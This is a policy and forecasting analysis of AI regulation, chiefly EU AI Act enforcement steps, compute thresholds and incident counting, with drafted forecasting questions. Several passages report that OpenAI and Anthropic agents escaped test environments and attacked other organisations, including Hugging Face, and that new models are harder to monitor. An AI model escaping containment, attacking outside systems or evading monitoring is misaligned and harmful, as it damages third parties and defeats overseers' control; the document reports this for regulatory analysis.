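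This forecast would most likely fail through a deal in which Congress overrides state AI laws in exchange for a federal standard. If the standard kept the reporting duties in SB 53 and added a funded regulator, people who hold the risk-prevention view should prefer it to a patchwork of state laws. If it kept none of the states' requirements, they would lose the only binding American rules written for frontier developers. A forecasting question about preemption alone would not distinguish these outcomes, so its writer should also ask whether developers would still have to report serious incidents to a public body.

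### The EU's enforcement ladder

A law can stay in force for decades without anyone enforcing it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a good place to watch for this because only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the authority to enforce them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities handle most other AI systems.

Providers have had to comply since August 2025. The Commission spent the first year helping them do so, as it had said it would in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It gained powers to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

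| Step | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance | Several rounds since August |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, if the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None announced |
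| Market restriction | 93 | Limit the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled | None announced |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in this order. If a provider refuses to hand over documents, the Commission could fine it without any evaluation. A provider can also offer commitments when the Commission is considering corrective measures, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. A count of fines would miss this use of the Commission's power.

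Sources differ on when the Commission first requested information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, also told reporters that the Commission had first used its powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which is probably where the date came from. The Commission publicly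 confirmed the requests on 1 September, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports, about a week after sending them.

Whether companies had to answer matters more. Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". In some EU laws, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, that phrase means a letter a company is free to ignore. In March 2024 the European Commission used the DSA to ask eight large services, including Google Search and TikTok, about the risks of generative AI. The Commission's *Commission sends requests for information on generative AI risks* (2024) explains that if a service failed to reply, the Commission could ask again by formal decision, and only then impose penalties for not replying. It sent Microsoft such a decision two months later, over its Bing search engine.

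The AI Act has no such gap for general-purpose models. *Article 91* (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026) requires a provider to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists refusal as a ground for a fine. The AI Act also provides for optional requests, but Mondaq describes them as part of separate rules for AI systems that the Office supervises. The August letters were therefore binding regardless of their heading.

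The Office sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. The second, about compliance with copyright law, went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission said more than 30 companies had received requests but didn't name them.

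In October the Commission named two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission had asked both about incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests. Uuk reports that in November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

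Some news outlets reported that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI before it had opened formal proceedings. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said in its title that an investigation had begun, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, also described the EU as investigating the two companies. But on 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was still only planning formal proceedings, for December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". A forecasting question that counted any credible report of an investigation would have resolved as Yes about two months too early.

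### Does the Act reach a model that nobody has released?

The outcome of the planned proceedings may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model before its release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the provider places it on the market. Some legal experts conclude that the Act therefore does not apply if a model escapes from a company's test environment before release.

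Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who reads the law differently. According to the official, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, and that a general duty shouldn't override a specific exemption. They could add that "affects the EU market" is a much looser test than the one lawmakers chose, "placed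 on the EU market". Bloomberg's sources say that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid most of the dispute. The argument is fairly strong against a company that already sells a closely related model in the EU, and weaker against one that sells nothing there.

The dispute makes a fine less likely for reasons that have little to do with the Commission's determination. A company has more reason to fight a penalty if it has a decent chance of winning on jurisdiction alone, and a cautious regulator may prefer to start with a case it can't lose. If the EU's courts sided with the companies, the Act would also not cover the period when some of the most dangerous testing happens. People who hold the risk-prevention view should count that as a serious flaw in the law, even if the AI Office had done everything right.

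### How long did enforcement take under older laws?

Forecasters can get a base rate from earlier EU laws on technology companies. The table includes two regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because they moved at very different speeds. It also includes the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms.

| Law and regulator | Duties applied from | First large fine | Wait |
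|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, France | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act, European Commission | March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act, European Commission | August 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | WhatsApp, €225 million, September 2021 | 39 months |

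Formal proceedings came much sooner than fines. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Markets Act in less than three weeks and its first under the DSA, against X, in just under four months. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027, its first cases under the AI Act will have taken about five months, a little longer than under the DSA but not suspiciously long.

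The DSA is probably the closest comparison for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces both itself and has to assess how a company manages a broad risk. The GDPR relies on national regulators, and most of the largest American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so one regulator received many of the biggest cases. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems also rely on national authorities, so they could be enforced at the same uneven pace.

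These waits help answer the previous chapter's question of whether the Commission will fine a general-purpose model provider at least €10 million in 2027 or 2028. Counted from August 2026, the four waits would put fines in April 2027, September 2027, November 2028 and November 2029. Three of those dates fall in 2027 or 2028, so the invented 30% chance in that chapter looks low, even though four cases are very few and the Commission now has to deal with an untested law, a dispute about its jurisdiction and an angry American president. A chance close to 50% seems more reasonable.

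A delay of one month could change the answer. If a case opened in mid-December 2026 and ran as long as the one against X, it would end in early December 2028, and the answer would be Yes. If it opened in mid-January 2027, it would end in early January 2029, and the answer would be No.

Companies may also pay less than the fine a regulator announces, or pay it much later. France's highest administrative court upheld the Google fine in 2020, but that same year a German court cut a €9.6 million GDPR penalty against the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000, and Britain's regulator reduced a proposed £183 million penalty against British Airways to £20 million. The gap is widest in Ireland, where by 2025 the regulator had imposed fines of several billion euros but collected only around 1% of the total, mostly because companies had appealed and don't have to pay until the courts finish.

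A company may still have to pay a fine that is under appeal, so the fine isn't a failure yet. But people who count fines should decide in advance whether to count those announced, upheld or collected, because the three totals can differ greatly. For a question that has to be settled within two years, it is best to count fines announced, using the date of the decision. The amount collected is a better guide to whether the Irish regulator deters anyone.

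### What can the states charge, and who does the work?

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, for example if a large developer fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow the safety framework it published. Starting in January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

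California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times as much. Such a company would not delay a valuable launch to avoid a $1 million penalty, but it might do so to avoid a public lawsuit in which the state demanded its internal emails. The first case under SB 53 would therefore be important evidence even if the fine were trivial. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so it would be easy to check court records for one. A year without enforcement in California would be weak evidence, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and, at the pace of the DSA, would produce its first fine in spring 2028.

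Staff numbers are available sooner than fines, and they limit how many cases a regulator can run. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 people across six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

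If every new post went to those two teams, they would have 110 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The shortfall is large, but the staff's skills probably matter more than their number. Ten engineers who could run their own tests on a frontier model would let the Office check what companies tell it, which it could not do by hiring ten more people to read the companies' documents.

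Budgets are useful to forecasters because governments publish them on a schedule. If the EU adopts its 2027 budget without most of the 38 posts, the forecast probability of an evaluation or a fine in 2028 should fall immediately, well before a count of cases could show any shortfall. New York's law creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, and the number of people that office hires in 2027 will be an early sign of whether the state intends to enforce the law.

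### What does a lack of fines mean?

At the end of 2027 the Commission may well have fined no AI company. Its defenders could attribute this to compliance and its critics to inaction. In the first year or so, the absence of fines should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the regime is working. If a well-run regime has a 15% chance of imposing a large fine in its first year and a failing one has a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio for no large fine is 85/95, or about 0.9. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the regime was well run would lower that to 47%.

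The absence of a fine becomes stronger evidence of failure as time passes. Suppose the chance of at least one fine within three years is 70% if the regime is succeeding and 25% if it is failing. Seeing no fine is then 0.4 times as likely under success as under failure (30/75), which lowers the probability that the regime is succeeding from 50% to 29%. But the 70% assumes that even a well-run regime will usually find something to punish, which the Commission's defenders could dispute.

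To tell whether a lack of fines reflects compliance or inaction, someone has to look for breaches without relying on the regulator. One duty in the AI Act makes this easy. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, so anyone with a list of providers can check online who has done so. The AI Office has already written to companies that hadn't. If nobody has been fined by the end of 2027 and most providers have published a decent summary, the threat of a penalty probably worked. If most still haven't, the lack of fines reflects inaction, and claims about a culture of compliance shouldn't change that conclusion.

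The duties that matter most for severe harm are harder to check this way. For example, an outsider can't tell whether a company properly tested a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. For those duties, the number of model evaluations under Article 92 is probably a better indicator than the number of fines, because an evaluation is how the Commission would find violations, and it shows that the Commission checked even if no fine follows.

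A shortage of fines can also be a sign of political pressure. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. Most frontier developers are American, so large fines under the AI Act also risk provoking tariffs. If the Commission fined a European provider for a minor breach but didn't act on more serious breaches by American providers, that would be quite strong evidence that it was choosing its targets for trade reasons.

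### Should the Commission punish early or talk first?

Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French AI risk organisation and one of those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

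The argument depends on how companies form expectations. In August 2026 no compliance department knew how strict the AI Office would be, so each had to guess when deciding how many people to hire and how much testing to do. An early penalty would lead every company to expect a stricter regulator at once, while a first year without penalties would lead managers to plan for a lenient one. After such a year, the Office would need more cases to change expectations as much as one early penalty would have.

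In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a more detailed version of this case in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined them. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every further enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This second request may be more important, because fines won't help much if the Office learns about breaches only from the companies that committed them.

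The European Commission has chosen to start with dialogue. An official told Soares that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and the Commission says a year of technical discussions has helped them improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that expects a penalty has a reason to send lawyers to these meetings instead of engineers, and there is some evidence that companies tell a friendly regulator more. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, at a time when it could not yet fine them for staying silent.

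A failed early case could also do lasting damage. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for breaking competition law, and a court annulled the decision nearly 13 years later. If the AI Office lost its first case over whether the law covers unreleased models, every developer would learn that it doesn't.

Dialogue only works on companies that take part. The second set of August requests went to companies that had neither published their training summaries nor talked to the Office, and further attempts at dialogue are unlikely to change that. The sensible policy is probably to fine one or two of those companies early, because their breach is visible and the jurisdiction is clear, while using information requests and evaluations on the frontier developers. Early fines would answer Touzet's point about expectations without risking the Office's reputation on its hardest legal argument.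 They wouldn't fully satisfy her, because she wants the Office to use its limited staff on the most capable models, and a missing training summary is a copyright matter that has very little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Two questions to forecast

A second general delay to the rules would probably need a formal proposal by about April 2027, because the EU took eight months to bring the Omnibus from proposal into force. If no proposal has appeared by that summer, forecasters can sharply raise their estimates of the chance that the rules will apply in December as scheduled.

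> Will the AI Act's requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply on 2 December 2027? The answer is Yes unless the EU's Official Journal shows that, by 11:59 pm Brussels time on 1 December 2027, an amendment is in force that repeals Articles 9 to 15 or postpones them for all the categories in Annex III. The answer does not change if an amendment covers only some categories or only companies below a certain size, if standards or national authorities are missing, or if officials promise not to enforce the rules.

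The second question covers the steps of the ladder that force a company to do something. It includes binding commitments, which a question about fines would exclude, but not the opening of proceedings, which takes the Commission little effort. Someone might put the chance of a Yes at 50% if EU enforcement is succeeding and 20% if it is failing, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

> Between 1 January 2027 and 30 June 2028, Brussels time, will the European Commission adopt a decision under the AI Act that requires a named provider of a general-purpose AI model to take corrective measures, restricts the availability of its model, makes its commitments legally binding, or fines it? The decision must be dated within that period. Information requests, model evaluations, the opening of proceedings and voluntary changes do not count. Later appeals do not change the answer. The answer will be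 based on the Commission's published decisions and press releases or, if they do not settle the matter, on reports from two independent news organisations that name the provider and describe the decision. If neither source shows such a decision by 30 September 2028, the answer is No.

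## Do compute thresholds cover the models they were written for?

The strictest duties in the EU, California and New York apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold badly, a regulator could enforce the law perfectly and still miss the most dangerous models, or spend most of its time on harmless ones.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures how fast a chip is. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, even official documents confuse the two.)

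A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in about two operations when the model predicts what comes next, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, or 9 × 10^24, which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Users might struggle to tell the two versions apart.

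Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, uses these numbers to estimate that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the leading companies publish neither number.

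### What happens when a model crosses a line?

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | If the model can also do a wide range of tasks, the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
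| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state |

Once a model's training compute reaches the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its provider must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs well in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before training ends. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

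The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one, which matters for companies just behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold and far below California's. Using outside estimates, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that neither Mistral nor the Canadian developer Cohere had reached California's threshold by the end of July 2026.

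### How many models will cross?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They start with all the computation that companies use for AI and assume it grows about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of another researcher's forecast (3.4 times) and the historical trend in training compute (6.3 times), and they admit the weights are subjective. They then assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

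The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share, because if one model uses half of all training compute, at most one other can be as large. Kumar and Manning let this share vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives their median for the total released by each date, with the 90% interval in brackets.

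| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

They checked the method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the evidence.

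Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP is a slightly better test of Kumar and Manning's forecasts. It includes nothing released after mid-2025 and has 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch thinks are probably below the line but can't rule out. Kumar and Manning's medians are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and a straight line between them gives 34 for mid-2025. That is very close to 33, but they published in April 2025, when the count was already about 30. The list ends too early to check their forecast of 77 for the end of 2026.

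Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that around 30 models will exceed the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projects over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the agreement is less reassuring because both projections use the same Epoch dataset, which leaves out many less prominent models.

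### Coverage, notifications and bunching

Coverage is the share of the most capable models that are subject to the law's strictest duties. If 18 of the 20 most capable models on sale in the EU carry systemic-risk duties, coverage is 90%. Coverage alone is easy to game, since a threshold of one FLOP would give 100%, so it should be reported with the share of regulated models that are among the 20 most capable. If the duties applied to 77 models, that share would be 23%, and if they applied to 165, it would be 11%.

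On the risk-prevention view, the first percentage matters most, because one missed model could cause the disaster. Someone with the innovation view would focus on the second and object to dozens of companies paying for evaluations of unremarkable models. A good threshold keeps both fairly high. To settle a question about coverage, a forecaster needs a public ranking of models and a public record of which ones the law covers. The Commission's list would provide that record in Europe. In California, a researcher could check whether each developer in the ranking has published the framework that SB 53 requires.

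The notification indicator divides the number of models providers have notified to the Commission by the number that outsiders think should qualify. A ratio near 1 would indicate success. A ratio of one third could mean that companies are hiding models or underestimating their compute, which is one reason campaigners want the EU to be able to verify compute claims. A low ratio could also mean that the outsiders counted the wrong models.

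The number of models notified to the Commission could easily differ from the 33 on Epoch's list. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market in August 2025 into compliance with the Act, and every released model on the list dates from then or earlier. Three of the 33 are video generators, and Kumar and Manning think it unclear whether such models count as general-purpose. They add that the Act doesn't cover Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, but may cover companies that modify someone else's model, which outside counts ignore. A forecaster would therefore learn almost nothing by dividing the number of notifications by 33. The Commission could resolve this by publishing how many notifications it has received and the release date of each model.

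Bunching happens when companies keep their models just below the threshold to avoid the duties above it. Economists see similar bunching in British tax data, where an unusual number of small firms report sales just under the level at which they must register for value-added tax. A researcher would check for it in AI by counting the models trained with 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and those trained with 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then comparing both counts with those from before the Act. A change from 10 models in each range to 18 below the threshold and 4 above it would suggest that companies were staying below it on purpose.

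Bunching just below a compute threshold would be bad news on the innovation view, since companies would be building worse models to escape paperwork. It would also worry people who care about severe harm, unless the smaller models were clearly safer. But an absence of bunching isn't necessarily good news, because companies don't bother to avoid duties that nobody enforces. Bunching at 10^25 would mostly reflect the behavior of companies behind the frontier, since the frontier developers' largest models passed that threshold long ago.

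Outsiders can't measure bunching well for closed models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the test models, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. If errors of this size are equally likely in both directions, a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP will appear to be above the threshold nearly half the time. The AI Office could measure bunching more accurately because it can demand providers' compute records, and it could publish the two counts without naming any company.

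### What the number leaves out

The formula of six times parameters times tokens covers only the main training run. Developers now do a good deal of further training, for example with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the computer strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the company with the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP this way, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. An outsider who relied on the model's parameters and tokens would wrongly conclude that it was under. The laws deal with this fairly well, since the EU counts computation over the whole training process and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

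Post-training also makes it unclear what counts as one model. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If a law treated every variant as a separate model, the total could be much higher than Epoch's for the same number of large training runs.

No threshold in these laws counts inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Many recent models do better on hard problems when given more time. A model that can't find a serious software flaw in ten seconds might find it in an hour, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

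Distillation lets a developer train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities for much less compute. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, solves much harder mathematics problems than GPT-4, released in 2023. Yet Epoch thinks o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, while GPT-4 is over that threshold at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o4-mini, so it may not be a distilled model. Lawmakers can write rules for distillation, as New York's legislature did in the bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

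Better training methods have a similar effect across the whole industry. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), an ability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2028 and 5 × 10^24 in 2029, when a company could build it without any systemic-risk duties. Bigger budgets also push more ordinary models over the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too low to exclude ordinary models and too high to catch small, dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt more of the ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

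Secrecy about training compute is the biggest problem for forecasters. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of its 33 models and as speculative for ten. It doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because the usual relationship between training compute and scores may not hold for them. Many of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the method can't be used for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five top developers use for research, training and inference. Such estimates could set an upper limit on the compute a company used for training, but they don't show how much went to each model. Even a precise question such as "Will at least 77 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026?" may therefore never get a reliable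 answer.

### A filter that needs maintenance

Kumar and Manning repeat an argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that a compute threshold is an initial filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. Defenders of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments don't just regulate dangerous abilities. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, but they know before they start roughly how much compute they will use. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and for them compliance costs little compared with training.

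This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for keeping it fixed. Belfield assumes the threshold will rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. He also says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do without huge amounts of compute. If 165 models cross the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, they will outnumber the 145 people who worked at the AI Office in July 2026, and the Office won't be able to look closely at many of them.

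Lawmakers could set the threshold relative to the training compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect a stable 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, which a regulator could plan for. But a company's duties would then depend on what its rivals train. A model that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous after another company trained one 20 times larger, but a purely relative rule would no longer cover new models of the first model's size.

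The AI Act partly makes up for the models its compute threshold misses by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Act's text (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risks that nobody has notified. This power to designate is probably the most important safeguard, because it is the only one that can cover a small but dangerous model. It isn't clear how ready the Commission is to use it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document listed the criteria for designation among the rules that the Commission would treat as a lower priority in 2026.

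The threshold has also moved slowly. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. In July 2025 it planned to brief EU countries that September on an update, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported a revision and wanted companies to have a way to rebut the presumption of risk. (The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted an easier route.) MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) summarises six reports on general-purpose models that the Commission's research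 arm published in October. The reports covered compute thresholds and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Whether a revision raises or lowers the threshold won't be enough to show if the regime is working. If the Commission raises it and also designates a few small models with dangerous abilities, it is probably directing its staff towards the real risks. If it raises the threshold without designating any models, people who hold the risk-prevention view should suspect that it mainly wanted to please France and Germany.

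### Questions for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters can check coverage without estimating compute by asking which models the Commission recognises. Suppose the question below has a 90% chance of a Yes if the EU regime is succeeding and a 60% chance if it is failing. Starting from even odds, a Yes raises the probability of success only to 60%, while a No lowers it to 20%. If the Commission has published nothing about a model, the question counts that model as missing, because the Act requires a public list.

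> On 31 December 2027, Brussels time, will the European Commission's public list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk include the flagship models of at least four of these five companies or their legal successors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI? A company's flagship is the model its website described on 1 October 2027 as its most capable general-purpose model available to customers in the EU. If the website described none or several that way, the flagship is the general-purpose model the company had most recently released in the EU by then. If the list names a model family, every model in that family counts as listed. If there is no public list, a model counts only if the Commission or the company has publicly stated by 31 December 2027 that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the model. The question is annulled if fewer than four of the companies offer a general-purpose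 model in the EU on 1 October 2027.

The other question is whether the Commission will use its power to designate a model on grounds other than compute. It can be resolved from the legal basis of the decision, so nobody has to know how much compute the model took. Such a designation is unlikely even if the regime is succeeding, but it would be strong evidence of success. If the chance of one is 25% under success and 5% under failure, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a designation would raise a 50% estimate of success to 83%. The absence of one would lower it only to 44%.

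> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, Brussels time, will the European Commission adopt a decision designating a general-purpose AI model as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, or a provision that replaces it? The decision must be dated within this period. A decision that follows an alert from the Act's scientific panel counts. A model that the Commission lists only because its training compute exceeded the threshold does not count. Later appeals or withdrawals do not change the answer. The answer will be based on the Commission's published decisions, press releases and list of models. If these do not settle the matter, it will be based on reports from two independent news organisations that name the model and describe the legal basis. If neither source shows such a decision by 31 March 2029, the answer is No.

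## Do incident counts show whether regulation works?

Compute thresholds decide which models regulators look at most closely. The obvious way to find out whether that attention makes anyone safer is to count AI incidents, the events in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, before and after a law takes effect. But a count includes only the incidents that somebody reports:

reported incidents = true incidents × share reported

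Suppose a country has 100 AI incidents a year and people report 20% of them, so the official count is 20. The country then passes a law that reduces incidents to 80 a year and requires companies to file reports, which raises the share reported to 60%. The official count more than doubles, to 48, even though there are fewer incidents.

The count can also fall because companies report a smaller share of incidents, for example after learning that reports lead to lawsuits. If true incidents rose to 150 but the share reported dropped to 10%, the official count would fall from 20 to 15.

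Estimating the true number of incidents requires a separate estimate of the share that companies report. One way to get it is to compare the regulator's list with another list. Suppose journalists working on their own find 10 incidents, and the regulator already has company reports on six of them. Companies then seem to report about 60% of incidents, so 48 reports suggest 80 actual incidents (48 ÷ 0.6). With only 10 incidents to check, though, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the true number between about 55 and 180. The two lists are also unlikely to be independent, because spectacular incidents tend to reach both the regulator and the newspapers. This overlap makes reporting look more complete than it is.

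### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other about how low it could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own crews, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

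In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots and controllers send in confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and analysts remove the names before publishing any. NASA runs the system because pilots might not report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

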